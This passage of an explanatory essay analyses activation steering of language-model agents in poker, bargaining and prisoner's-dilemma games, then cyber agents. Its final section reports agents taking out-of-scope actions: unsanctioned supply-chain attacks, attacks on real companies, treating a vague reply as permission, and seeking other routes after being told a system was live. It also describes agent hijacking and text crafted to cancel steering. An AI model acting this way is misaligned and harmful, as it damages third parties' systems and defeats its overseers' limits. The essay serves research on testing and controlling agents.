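The choice of equilibrium does affect results against players who make mistakes. If the second player calls every bet, even with a jack, the first player loses 0.056 chips per hand with $c = 0$ but gains 0.111 with $c = 1/3$, because it now bets its kings and always gets called. Leal found the same pattern in the trained players. Their worst-case results were nearly identical, while their results against a fixed opponent who folded too often changed steadily with the bluffing rate. Owners could therefore choose the equilibrium that suits the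 opponents they expect, without giving a cleverer opponent anything to exploit.

All of this happens in training, and the finished player needs no vector. Its exploitability is low because the rest of the strategy adjusts to the new bluffing rate. Activation steering skips that adjustment. It may be more like another of Leal's experiments, in which the reference was not an equilibrium and never reset, so it kept pulling the Kuhn players away from equilibrium. Their median exploitability, measured as the total both sides could gain by switching to a best response, ranged from about 0.08 to 0.25 chips. For comparison, doubling the jack bets in the earlier example makes the first player exploitable by 0.11 chips.

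### Steering what a language model believes

Steering how often an agent bluffs changes what its opponents believe about it. Researchers can also try to steer what the agent believes about its opponents. Sobotka and colleagues tried this with the open-weight language models Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20B in three kinds of game.

In the matrix games, two players repeatedly choose between A and B at the same time. The model sees the payoffs and the history, but has to infer the fixed probabilities with which its opponent chooses each option. The poker game is an enlarged version of Kuhn poker with three players, 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting. In The Chameleon, a party game, four players each give a one-word clue to a secret word. One of them, the chameleon, doesn't know the word and has to blend in while the others try to identify the chameleon.

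To measure a model's beliefs, the researchers recorded its activations at the last word of the prompt, just before it chose an action, and trained linear probes to predict hidden facts from them, such as the opponent's strategy, the opponent's card or the identity of the chameleon. They also asked the models about these facts directly. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the researchers had to use the model's word representations instead of a trained probe.

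A probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of linear predictor on the raw facts in the prompt. It did nearly as well as the probes at predicting the opponent's strategy, which mostly requires counting past choices. But it did no better than chance at identifying the game's equilibrium or which of two types the opponent was, while the probes did clearly better. So the model had computed at least part of the answer.

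For steering, they used the probe's weights as the vector, as Karvonen did in one of his chess experiments. In the poker game, for example, they pushed the model towards believing that an opponent held a higher card. They compared its action probabilities with those from a game in which the opponent did hold such a card. They counted a trial as a success if steering moved the probabilities closer to those from that game, so a useless vector would succeed about half the time.

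In the matrix games, steering succeeded in around 70% of trials. In poker, the success rate for gpt-oss-20B was close to the 50% expected by chance. The Chameleon results were also near chance, which the researchers attribute to the untrained vector they had to use for secret words. These tests each used a single position and measured only whether the action probabilities moved in the right direction, not how far they moved or whether the model won more.

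The poker comparison may put steering at a slight disadvantage. An opponent that really holds a higher card also bets differently, and those bets are part of the model's input. In the steered case, the bets were unchanged and only the vector indicated a stronger hand. Some of the gap between the two cases could therefore come from the difference in bets rather than from a weak link between belief and action. The vector may also capture only part of how the model represents the opponent's card.

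Another result, which doesn't depend on steering, suggests that the link is weak. For 1,000 matrix games, the researchers calculated the payoff of always choosing the best action given the belief the probe decoded. This strategy beat the model's own play in about 95% of games for all three models. Any gain, however small, counts toward that figure, but the average gains weren't tiny. Llama's own play captured only 34.4% of the possible improvement over choosing at random, even though its decoded beliefs were almost accurate enough for perfect play.

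One cause was a bias toward the letter A. When the better action was called A, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but it was much less reliable when the better action was called B. Swapping the labels showed that the bias depended on the letter, not the order in which the options appeared. Adding the models' decoded beliefs to the prompt reduced this bias and changed their actions substantially, but it didn't consistently raise their payoffs.

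A small program that reads the model's belief from the probe and picks the best action would work well against the fixed opponents in these matrix games, but it could be dangerous against an adaptive opponent. In Kuhn poker, a player with a queen who always acts on its belief will call every bet if it thinks the chance of a jack is 26% and fold every time if it thinks the chance is 24%. An opponent could exploit either habit, and a steering vector that shifted the belief by two percentage points would switch the player from one to the other. The weak link between belief and action in these models keeps them from making full use of accurate beliefs, but it also limits the harm from inaccurate ones.

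Beliefs also became less responsive as games went on. In some of the matrix games, the prompt described two possible types of opponent, and the model had to work out which one it faced. After the opponent chooses action $a_t$, Bayes' rule requires the model's belief $b_t$ to change by

$$\log\frac{b_t(1)}{b_t(2)} - \log\frac{b_{t-1}(1)}{b_{t-1}(2)} = \log\frac{\pi_1(a_t)}{\pi_2(a_t)}$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the action probabilities of the two types. In one example, type one plays A 28% of the time and type two plays it 63% of the time. Each A should therefore multiply the odds of type two by 2.25. A model that changes its log-odds by only half the right amount would multiply them by 1.5.

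Sobotka and colleagues measured the correlation between the changes in belief that the probes detected and those that Bayes' rule requires. The correlation fell below half its starting value by round 10 in the matrix games and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. In Llama's matrix games, the early changes were about the right size and the later ones were too small. The model's beliefs responded less and less to the evidence, but they didn't start to move in the opposite direction.

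For Llama, probes could also recover the opponent's first and most recent actions more easily than those in between. The researchers suggest that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating early, cheating in the middle and cooperating again near the end, but they didn't test one. If the pattern affects how the model plays, a vector tested in the first few rounds could have quite a different effect later, when new evidence does less to correct a steered belief.

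Newer models did better on the tests that don't require access to activations. GPT-5.4 mini could have improved its payoff by acting on its stated beliefs in only 8.5% of two-action games, but in 28.1% of three-action games. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before they answered, showed little of the preference for particular letters, and their belief updates deteriorated more slowly. Nobody outside the companies can add vectors to these models, so it isn't known whether their actions would follow a steered belief more closely.

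Neither Leal nor Sobotka and colleagues measured how much a steering vector changes an agent's exploitability. Kuhn poker would be a good place to start. A small network can learn to play it well, and a computer can find the exact best response to the steered network almost instantly, without the months of adversarial training that Go requires. Researchers could compare vectors that change the policy by the same amount and see which ones keep bluffs and strong bets in proportion. They could also score each vector against a fixed equilibrium opponent to see how much of the damage this test fails to detect.

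## Steering agents that negotiate

Researchers can calculate exactly how much a steering vector lowers a Kuhn poker player's expected winnings, because the game has a value that an equilibrium strategy guarantees, on average, against any opponent. No strategy for negotiating a price has that guarantee, since a seller who does well with one sensible buyer may fail to reach a deal with another. A habit that would lose money at poker can also make money in a negotiation.

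### When it pays to be predictable

Suppose two people each privately write down how much of $100 they want. If the demands total $100 or less, both get what they asked for, and otherwise neither gets anything. Demands of $50 and $50 form an equilibrium, because a person who asked for more would leave both with nothing, and a person who asked for less would get less. The same is true of $70 and $30, or $99 and $1. A person who always asks for $50 therefore gets nothing from a partner who always asks for $70, although each demand belongs to some equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, strategies from different equilibria can't fail together in this way.

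Now let one person announce a demand of 90 and make it impossible to change. The other can take 10 or nothing. The economist Thomas Schelling made this argument famous in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960): a negotiator who visibly can't back down has an advantage over one who can. Let $\sigma^*(\pi)$ be the reply that earns the counterparty most once it knows the agent's strategy $\pi$. An agent that commits in public can then earn

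$$\max_\pi V(\pi, \sigma^*(\pi))$$

In a two-player zero-sum game, this value equals $V^*$, so a player never gains by being predictable. In the demand game, it is nearly $100.

A constant steering vector is a bit like a commitment, since it pushes the agent the same way in every negotiation and the agent can't remove it. But the owner can quickly remove it, so a buyer who hears that a selling agent "cannot go below 70" has only the owner's word for it. The claim might become credible if the agent repeatedly walks away from offers of 69.

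### What impatience costs

Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining model narrows the many possible splits to one by adding an order of moves and a penalty for delay. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of 1, starting with player 1. The other player either accepts the proposal or makes a counterproposal one round later. Each round of delay multiplies the value of a deal to player $i$ by a discount factor $\delta_i$, so a player whose factor is near 1 loses little by waiting. Albayaydh and Zhao use the model as a benchmark for language-model agents.

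Let $x$ be player 1's share when player 1 proposes, and $y$ player 2's share when player 2 proposes. Player 2 will accept an offer worth as much as waiting a round to propose, which is $\delta_2 y$, so player 1 offers exactly that. The same reasoning applies with the roles reversed:

$$1 - x = \delta_2\, y, \qquad 1 - y = \delta_1\, x \qquad \Rightarrow \qquad x = \frac{1-\delta_2}{1-\delta_1\delta_2}$$

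With both factors at 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.526. Suppose steering makes player 1 act as if its factor were different, while player 2's factor stays at 0.9 and player 2 knows about the change.

| Factor that player 1 acts on | Player 1's share if it proposes first | Player 1's share if player 2 proposes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.357 | 0.286 |
| 0.90 | 0.526 | 0.474 |
| 0.95 | 0.690 | 0.655 |

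A vector that makes the agent a little too eager to settle reduces its share by about a third once player 2 finds out about the vector, or once the agent reveals its eagerness by asking for less. Until then, player 1 can still ask for 0.526 and get it, because player 2 doesn't expect to do better by waiting.

The bottom row would seem odd to a poker player, because the agent earns more when steering makes it misjudge its own interests. Its true factor is still 0.9. The agent gains only if player 2 knows about the steering. Suppose both owners steer their agents to act on 0.95, and each agent believes the other acts on 0.9. Each then offers 0.310 but holds out for 0.655, so they never agree. The vector would have looked excellent in a test against an unsteered partner who knew about the steering.

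Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that language models may start out too ready to concede. A possible explanation they offer is that training on human ratings tends to reward agreeable answers, which could lead a model to concede early even when it has worked out that it shouldn't. If this is right, an unsteered model may already belong nearer the top row of the table, and a vector towards toughness would partly correct that fault.

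Their experiments also give a reason to treat Rubinstein's shares as benchmarks rather than forecasts. Each of two models took part in 30 auctions whose rules make it best to bid one's exact valuation. One model did so every time, and the other did so in 3.3% of trials.

### Agents that learned only from themselves

The board game Diplomacy shows how having many equilibria affects an agent that has trained only against copies of itself. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by holding 18 of them. All players submit their orders at the same time. A unit can support a neighbour's attack, so two players who trust each other can overpower a third. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through moves. The game as a whole is zero-sum, but any two players can gain together at the expense of the other five.

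Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA without any human games. It was superhuman in a popular two-player variant, France against Austria. In the seven-player game, a single DORA underperformed among six bots trained on human games, and a single human-trained bot did extremely badly among six DORAs. DORA thus played well among other DORAs, but its habits didn't fit with those of the human-trained bots. The researchers call this the first strong evidence of multiple equilibria in Diplomacy.

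Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explain why unlimited computing power wouldn't have helped. With enough computing power, self-play can in principle solve any finite two-player zero-sum game. But games where cooperation matters may have many workable conventions, and people use only a few of them. Agents that developed their own language, for example, would almost certainly not arrive at English.

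Their remedy was to penalise the search for straying from human play. A network trained on human games supplies a probability $\tau(a)$ for each action $a$, and the search looks for the strategy $\pi$ that maximises

$$u(\pi) - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

where $u$ is the expected reward and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Once the search has settled on a value $Q(a)$ for each action, the result is approximately

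$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

Suppose people choose a familiar order 90% of the time and an alternative 10% of the time, and the alternative is worth 0.1 more. The agent picks the alternative 11% of the time with $\lambda = 1$, 23% with $\lambda = 0.1$, and 94% with $\lambda = 0.02$.

The finished agent, Diplodocus, assumes that the other players have a range of $\lambda$ values but plays with a low one itself. It therefore expects human habits from others without having to follow them. In a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, each game had one bot and six people. The two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games. People could respond freely to the bot within a game, but all players were anonymous, so nobody could recognise it from an earlier game and use what they had learned.

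Cicero, which Meta announced in November 2022, took the same approach to the full game, in which players negotiate in free text. A planning module related to the one in Diplodocus chose Cicero's intended moves and predicted the other players' moves, and a language model wrote messages to fit those plans. In 40 games in an online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

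The penalty is the useful part for steering. It measures distance from human play much as policy change measures distance from the unsteered network, except that the formula swaps the two sets of probabilities. A language model has learned from human text, so a vector with a small policy change should leave it within conventions that people understand. But the Diplomacy search departs from human habits only where it estimates that doing so will improve its results, whereas a vector changes the model's behavior whether or not the change helps. DORA's results also suggest caution about experiments in which a steered model negotiates with a copy of itself, because two copies may cooperate well for reasons that don't apply to other partners.

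### Generous words and generous choices

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) steered a small open language model, Qwen 2.5-7B, for altruism. They collected its answers to 50 moral dilemmas with instructions to be selfless and with instructions to put itself first, then took the difference between the two sets' average activations at layer 20 of 28. They added this vector while the model made a single decision in each of six games.

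One was the dictator game, in which the model receives a hypothetical $100 and decides how much to give away. It gave $15 on average without the steering vector and as much as $55 with the vector at a strength of 3. The recipient has no move to make in this game, so the result measures generosity rather than bargaining.

Subtracting the same vector worked poorly as a way to make the model a tougher negotiator. Down to a strength of −2 the model became slightly more selfish, but beyond that its offers rose again. This happened in both the dictator game and the ultimatum game, where the other player can reject a split and leave both with nothing. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not be the opposite of altruism inside the model. At strengths near 5 in either direction, the model also began to give reasons that didn't match its choices and occasionally switched into Chinese.

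More worryingly, steering can change the model's words more than its choices. In one game, the model had cost the other player $100 and could pay compensation. When the steering strength increased from 0 to 5, the altruism rating that another language model gave the answers tripled, but the payment rose by only 50%.

Steering a model with a forgiveness vector sometimes moved its words and choices in opposite directions. Sun and Zhang tested the vector in eight situations, most involving a partner who had behaved badly. In the trust game, the model can send a partner up to $100, the money triples on the way, and the partner decides how much to return. As the steering strength rose, the model sounded more forgiving but sent less. The more strongly steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent around $30 as a cautious first step, while the less steered model tended to sympathise with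 the partner and consider the possible gains.

Whether that caution is a mistake depends on the partner. If the model sends $s$ dollars and the partner returns a fraction $r$ of the tripled amount, the model ends up with

$$100 + (3r - 1)\,s$$

Each dollar sent earns 50 cents if the partner returns half, and is lost if the partner returns nothing. Sun and Zhang's prompts described the partner's past behavior, but no partner replied, so these are all single-position tests. They can't show whether the vector raises or lowers the model's earnings, but they do show that an owner who judges a steered negotiator by the tone of its messages could badly mispredict its behavior.

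Sun and Zhang also built a vector for how altruistic the model expects others to be. This vector changed the model's predictions about the other player more than the altruism vector did, so the two are at least partly separate. If an agent uses its own steered network to simulate counterparties such as buyers, steering it to be generous needn't make it expect equal generosity from them, though it may make it expect somewhat more.

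### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

*Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (Ong, Lye and colleagues, 2025) describes closed-loop tests in which Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, played ten-round games of the prisoner's dilemma while steered along the Big Five personality traits. The model reasoned in writing before each choice. If both prisoners cooperate, each serves one year, and if both defect, each serves three. If only one cooperates, that prisoner serves five years and the other goes free.

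Some of the opponents were scripts. The unsteered model typically never cooperated with a script that always defects, and steering it towards agreeableness raised its rate of cooperation by 0.44. Ong and colleagues call this rate exploitability, but it measures how often the model cooperates with one fixed opponent, not how much it loses to a best response. We can convert the rate into a loss, because each round of cooperation with a defector adds two years to the model's sentence. Over ten rounds, the agreeable model serves about nine years more than the 30 it would serve by always defecting.

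A partner chosen to do damage isn't the only danger, because a merely self-interested one may also learn to cheat. After a defection by an opponent that chose at random, the unsteered model typically hit back every time. Agreeableness lowered that rate by 0.75, to about 0.25. Suppose a partner has been cooperating, defects once and then goes back to cooperating, and suppose the model retaliates for at most one round, with probability $q$. The partner saves one year when it defects and risks serving five years instead of one in the next round. Cheating pays if

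$$4q < 1$$

The partner loses three years by cheating when $q = 1$ and breaks exactly even when $q = 0.25$. The rates are medians over games against a random script, so the exact break-even shouldn't be given much weight, but the steering seems to have removed nearly all of the deterrent to cheating. A good strategy in this game cooperates only if the other side does, whereas a constant vector pushes towards cooperation whatever the other side has done.

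Steering the model toward agreeableness also made it more honest. In another set of games, the players announced their moves before making them. The unsteered model typically lied in 70% of rounds, while the agreeable model typically lied in none against a script designed to be altruistic and in 10% against a selfish one. The selfish script defected whatever the model announced, so the model gained nothing by being honest with it.

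Only the last set of games used a second language model as the opponent, and it was steered too. Two agreeable players together served 60% fewer years in prison than two unsteered ones. A pair serves between two and six years per round, or 20 to 60 over ten rounds, so the unsteered pair must have served at least 50 years and the agreeable pair at most 24. The unsteered players can therefore have both cooperated in at most a quarter of the rounds. But agreeable players also did worst when Ong and colleagues compared each player's own sentence with its partner's. The second model could react to earlier rounds but didn't learn from one game to the next, so nobody tested what a partner would do after fifty games with an agreeable opponent.

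An owner deciding whether to steer a purchasing agent this way would need to know what kind of agents it will negotiate with. If most suppliers use similarly agreeable agents, the steering helps everyone, but one supplier with an unsteered agent can then do very well at the others' expense.

### Searching for a cooperative feature

A vector for a whole personality trait may change more of a model's behavior than intended. Chojnacki (2025), in *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, tried narrower vectors from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, in the hope that each feature stands for one idea. He steered the model by adding a single feature's direction to its activations.

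His test covered the fourth round of a prisoner's dilemma, after each of the 64 possible histories of the first three rounds. In Llama 3 8B, the average probability of defection was 47% when he added a feature that responds to phrases such as "good faith" and 75% when he subtracted it. The paper reports this difference as a reduction of 28 percentage points, but the unsteered model defected about 70% of the time, so adding the feature reduced defection by about 23 points. In the smaller Gemma 2B, steering with a feature for "sacrifice" moved the average probability between 22% and 69%, compared with about 55% without steering.

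A feature's name is a poor guide to its effect. A "trust" feature in Gemma had little effect (47% against 50%), while one for "environment" had a substantial effect. Chojnacki tried 2,339 features in Gemma 2B alone, so selection may have slightly inflated some of the largest effects. Steering with an unrelated feature could also make the model stop answering with either of the two allowed moves.

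Each test covers a single position, because the histories came from a list. The average also doesn't show how the player's behaviour depends on the history, which matters most in a repeated game. A defection rate of 47% could describe a player who defects about half the time after any history, or one who nearly always cooperates with cooperators and nearly always punishes defectors. A partner would treat these two players very differently. Chojnacki plots the results for each history, and for the good-faith feature nearly all of them move in the same direction, which suggests that the feature softens responses to defectors as well as to cooperators.

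In an earlier part of his study, he had a larger model, Mixtral, play 250 games against opponents that moved at random. Even with the same prompt and very little randomness in the model's choices, it sometimes defected in more than 60% of rounds against an opponent that never defected, and sometimes hardly at all. With this much variation, small effects of steering would be hard to detect in closed-loop tests without a great many games.

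### When the other side learns

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) used an opponent that adapts. Both players were copies of a model with 2 billion parameters. The learner updated its weights after every 20-round episode to earn more. The shaper updated only after five such episodes, so its training rewarded it for changing what the learner learned. The study didn't add a vector to either player, but its results show how learning can change a negotiating agent.

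| Game | Two ordinary learners, each | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

The figures are average rewards per round, so higher is better. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated just often enough to keep the learner cooperating, then gradually stopped. The learner ended up worse off than if both had always defected.

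In chicken, two drivers head for each other and the one who swerves gets less, but if neither swerves the result is terrible for both. Two ordinary learners always ended up with one swerving and the other not, and which one swerved was random. When a shaper played a learner, the shaper stopped swerving early in training and the learner came to swerve instead. This is Schelling's commitment again, except that the shaper made its threat credible by carrying it out, without needing to announce it.

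Matching pennies is zero-sum, and the learner could have protected itself completely by choosing at random. The shaper's two winning outcomes, two heads and two tails, came up about equally often, so the learner wasn't just repeating one side of the coin. Its choices must have followed a pattern the shaper could predict. An agent can therefore be badly exploited in a zero-sum game simply because it keeps adapting.

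Shaping can also help both sides. In the stag hunt, two players get the most by hunting a stag together, but a player who hunts a stag alone gets little or nothing, so hunting hares is safer. Nine in ten pairs of ordinary learners settled for hares, but with a shaper in the pair, both players ended up hunting stags in every run.

An agent with fixed weights and a fixed steering vector learns nothing, so other agents can't shape its learning, but it can unintentionally shape theirs. A partner that trains against a steered agent that rarely retaliates will learn to cheat, and a partner that trains against one that reliably walks away from bad offers will learn to make better ones. The steered agent's owner may well learn too, and so can be shaped. If the owner weakens a toughness vector whenever deals fall through, a patient supplier can walk out of a few negotiations it would have been happy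 to conclude and get a softer agent next month.

### Live bargaining in 2026

A brief search of research papers found no experiment that adds a steering vector to an agent in live bargaining, where both sides make offers and counteroffers. Recent studies of unsteered and retrained negotiators indicate where a vector would be likely to have an effect, most obviously in the opening offer.

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, had models sell an item to copies of themselves, 100 times each. They expressed every price as a position between the seller's cost and the buyer's limit. The rank correlation between the opening offer and the final price was 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, studied negotiations over several issues and also found that opening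 offers largely determined the final agreements. A correlation doesn't prove that the opening offer causes the final price, especially when the same model is both buyer and seller. Researchers could settle this by adding a steering vector for the first message only. If the final price moved about as much as the opening offer did, that would mean the opening offer largely determines the final price.

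Ríos and colleagues also noticed that sellers with different costs often opened at the same round number, frequently 50. They regard this as a bias that others might exploit, but it also helps sellers hide their costs. If a seller with a cost of 22 and one with a cost of 38 both ask for 50, the buyer learns nothing about either cost from the offer. A vector that made sellers reason more carefully about their opening offers could also make those offers reveal more, much as betting only with a king reveals a player's card in Kuhn poker.

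Changing what an agent believes about the other side looks less promising. Cosentino and colleagues gave agents information about their partners' preferences. The agents took it in early and accurately and often responded to it, but it didn't reliably improve their deals because they didn't reliably pair their concessions with gains on the issues they cared about most. Requiring agents to state what they wanted in return for each concession made single turns look more strategic but didn't make the final agreements more efficient, so a single-position test that scored those turns would have wrongly counted the change as a success.

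Training can produce firmer negotiators. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes small models trained by trial and error to bargain over second-hand goods and other deals. It reports that the untrained buyer's opening offers were almost exactly at its own target price, with only 3% below it, which left no room to concede. After training, the models conceded more selectively, and phrases such as "final offer" appeared in 13.3% of messages. Such phrases commit an agent only if it keeps to them. Given how Sun and Zhang's forgiveness vector behaved, a vector for firmness might well make an agent say "final offer" without making it hold to that offer, and a supplier that dealt with the agent regularly would soon ignore the phrase.

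In *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), the emotion assigned to a buyer or seller changed how quickly the seller lowered its price. Happy buyers often reached agreement without getting large concessions, which is good for the seller but may not be what the buyer's employer wants.

A steering vector could look good on one score and bad on another. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) measures how often supply-chain agents reach a deal, how many rounds they take, how much of the possible joint gain they realise, and how much of that gain remains after the cost of delay. In its theoretical benchmark, rational agents agree within two rounds whenever a deal would benefit both. A vector that makes a seller tougher might raise the seller's profit but worsen all four measures, while one that makes the seller more agreeable might lead to more deals, including some the seller should have refused.

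*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) uses a simulation to show the difference between reaching an agreement and benefiting from it. Six countries negotiate tariffs and trade shares, and the signed terms then take effect. An agent that simply reasoned step by step reached agreement 75% of the time but scored only 57.1 on an index of its economy's health. A second agent scored 68.8. It profiles each opponent's trustworthiness, predictability and readiness to concede, and revises its strategy between episodes without changing the model's weights. Over 20 episodes its score rose from 58.2 to 73.2, while a version that couldn't learn between episodes finished at 65.2.

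That kind of agent would make a good adaptive opponent for a steered one. A vector for agreeableness changes how readily an agent concedes, and the profile would reflect that change after a few episodes. A researcher could compare the steered agent's results in episodes 1 and 20 to see how much of the vector's effect remains once the opponent has detected it.

Some designers avoid the problem by not letting the language model set prices. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) describes a freight system in which a fixed program computes every number according to a theory of concessions, and the model only writes the messages. A steering vector in that model could make the agent warmer or blunter without changing its offers. It could still change how the other side responds to those offers, and unless something checks the wording, an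 agent steered to be warm enough might promise a delivery date that the pricing program has no record of.

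## Steering cyber agents and agents that read hostile text

A freight agent can promise an impossible delivery date, a kind of mistake that doesn't exist in chess because the program can choose only legal moves. The agent also reads what its counterparty writes, which gives the counterparty a way to influence it that no chess player has. Agents that attack or defend computer networks face both problems, and testers in 2026 published detailed records of how such agents behave.

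### Actions outside the task

An open set of actions weakens the guarantee that comes from capping the policy change. Suppose an unsteered agent never acts outside its task, and steering changes its policy by an average of $\kappa$ per action over $T$ actions. Let $q$ be the probability that the steered agent also stays within the task for the whole run. The KL divergence between the two agents' complete runs is $T\kappa$. Sorting those runs into "stayed inside" and "went outside" can't increase the divergence, so $\ln(1/q) \le T\kappa$, and

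$$\Pr(\text{at least one outside action}) \le 1 - e^{-T\kappa}$$

With the policy change of 0.1 that Poupart and colleagues used for each chess tactic, the limit on the risk of a forbidden action is 98% after 40 actions. With a change of 0.0005, the limit is 2% after 40 actions but 61% after 1,900, about the length of one cyber run that Anthropic has analysed. The real risk should be lower, because a steering vector would reach these limits only if its whole effect was to make forbidden actions more likely. But a small policy change doesn't rule out a new kind of behaviour, and a single-position test that offers the agent a list of acceptable choices can't detect such behaviour.

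Agents sometimes leave their task even when nobody steers them. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software that the target uses. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, and when an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, it sometimes treated that as approval.

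AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. In its view, the main limitation is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. The test involved no steering, so it doesn't show whether a vector would make such attacks more or less common, but it does provide a baseline for finding out. Showing reliably that a vector lowers the rate from 29.2% to 20% would take about 340 runs with the vector and 340 without.

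In July, AISI had already identified 19 out-of-scope actions by agents on the real internet. They occurred in 10 of 122 runs, with 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI explains that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. The agents also had live internet access so that they could download tools, and a ban on using the internet would have blocked those downloads too. Unlike a chess program, whose code enforces the rules, these agents had to work out their limits from a few sentences.

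Giving a cyber agent a short list of permitted commands would remove much of what makes it useful. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, December 2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network in which AISI deliberately planted no attack route. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run by forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A misconfigured router also left a gap in AISI's own boundary, giving the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

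Zero Energy is a closed-loop test with an open set of actions, but it has no adaptive opponent. Its defences were automatic, and no person or AI responded to the intrusion. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns that the results aren't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

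Such runs can last for many hours, so it matters whether an agent that has left its task will return to it. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during exercises that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. In one of them, an internal research model recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 50% chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If whatever kept it going through the first ten actions persisted, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth, and the same uncertainty would apply to a steering vector that made stopping slightly more likely.

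### Text that shifts the activations

A chess opponent can change the network's activations only by making legal moves. The Go adversaries managed to exploit even that narrow channel, and a web page or an email is a much wider one. Let $h(c)$ be the activations after an agent has read the context $c$. If the context also contains a hostile passage, they become $h(c) + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the shift caused by the passage. With steering as well, the later layers receive

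$$h(c) + \Delta + \alpha v$$

The two shifts can be very similar. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), which describes software for working with activations, mentions a method that computes $v$ as the difference between activations with and without an instruction in the input. Such a vector is the average effect of a piece of text on the network's activations.

A counterparty could therefore try to write text that undoes the steering. The part of $\Delta$ that lies along the steering vector has a strength of $(v \cdot \Delta)/\lVert v \rVert^2$. If the owner steers with $\alpha = 2$ and the passage contributes −1.5, a net strength of 0.5 remains at that layer. Exact cancellation is unlikely, because the effect of a passage depends on the rest of the context and spreads across many layers. But the counterparty can keep trying new sentences against a strength that the owner usually sets only once.

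Researchers can also use hostile text to find a steering direction. *The Model's Tell* (2026) studies requests that try to make a model reveal protected text. To find the direction, it compares activations from successful attacks with those from failed ones, leaving out harmless requests. Comparing hostile requests with harmless ones would also have captured differences in topic and wording. It then steers the model along this direction at the last position of the prompt and measures how much protected text the answer contains.

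Hostile text already works against deployed agents. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that US government testers took control of ChatGPT Agent in about half of their attempts. They combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking, in which text that the agent reads redirects it. The success rate is for the combined attack, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the text.

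Text from the agent's owner also competes for influence over the agent, and its effect can fade quickly. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident from points near harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only named systems were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% when one of its own turns followed the reminder, and 40% when three did. It never stopped without a reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity makes it more likely to continue.

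A steering vector acts at full strength on every step, so its effect might last longer than that of an instruction the model read many turns ago. But a vector can't specify which systems are in scope, and a vector for caution might make an agent hesitate before every action, including those its owner wants.

Text from the other side can also prevent harm. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company after mistaking it for the fictional target of its exercise. In replays, it acted against the company's system about 69% of the time. When Anthropic added a notice to the system's output saying that access was not permitted, the rate fell to about 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read from the system without changing anything. A public record showing that the company had existed for years made no difference, because the model already knew the company was real and assumed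 it had permission.

Mythos 5 responded differently. At one decision point, stronger evidence that its environment was real raised the share of replays in which it said it was real from about 11% to 88%, but it still took out-of-scope actions in about 45% of them. Like Sun and Zhang's persona vectors, the evidence changed what the model said more than what it chose to do. A blunt statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from continuing by its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

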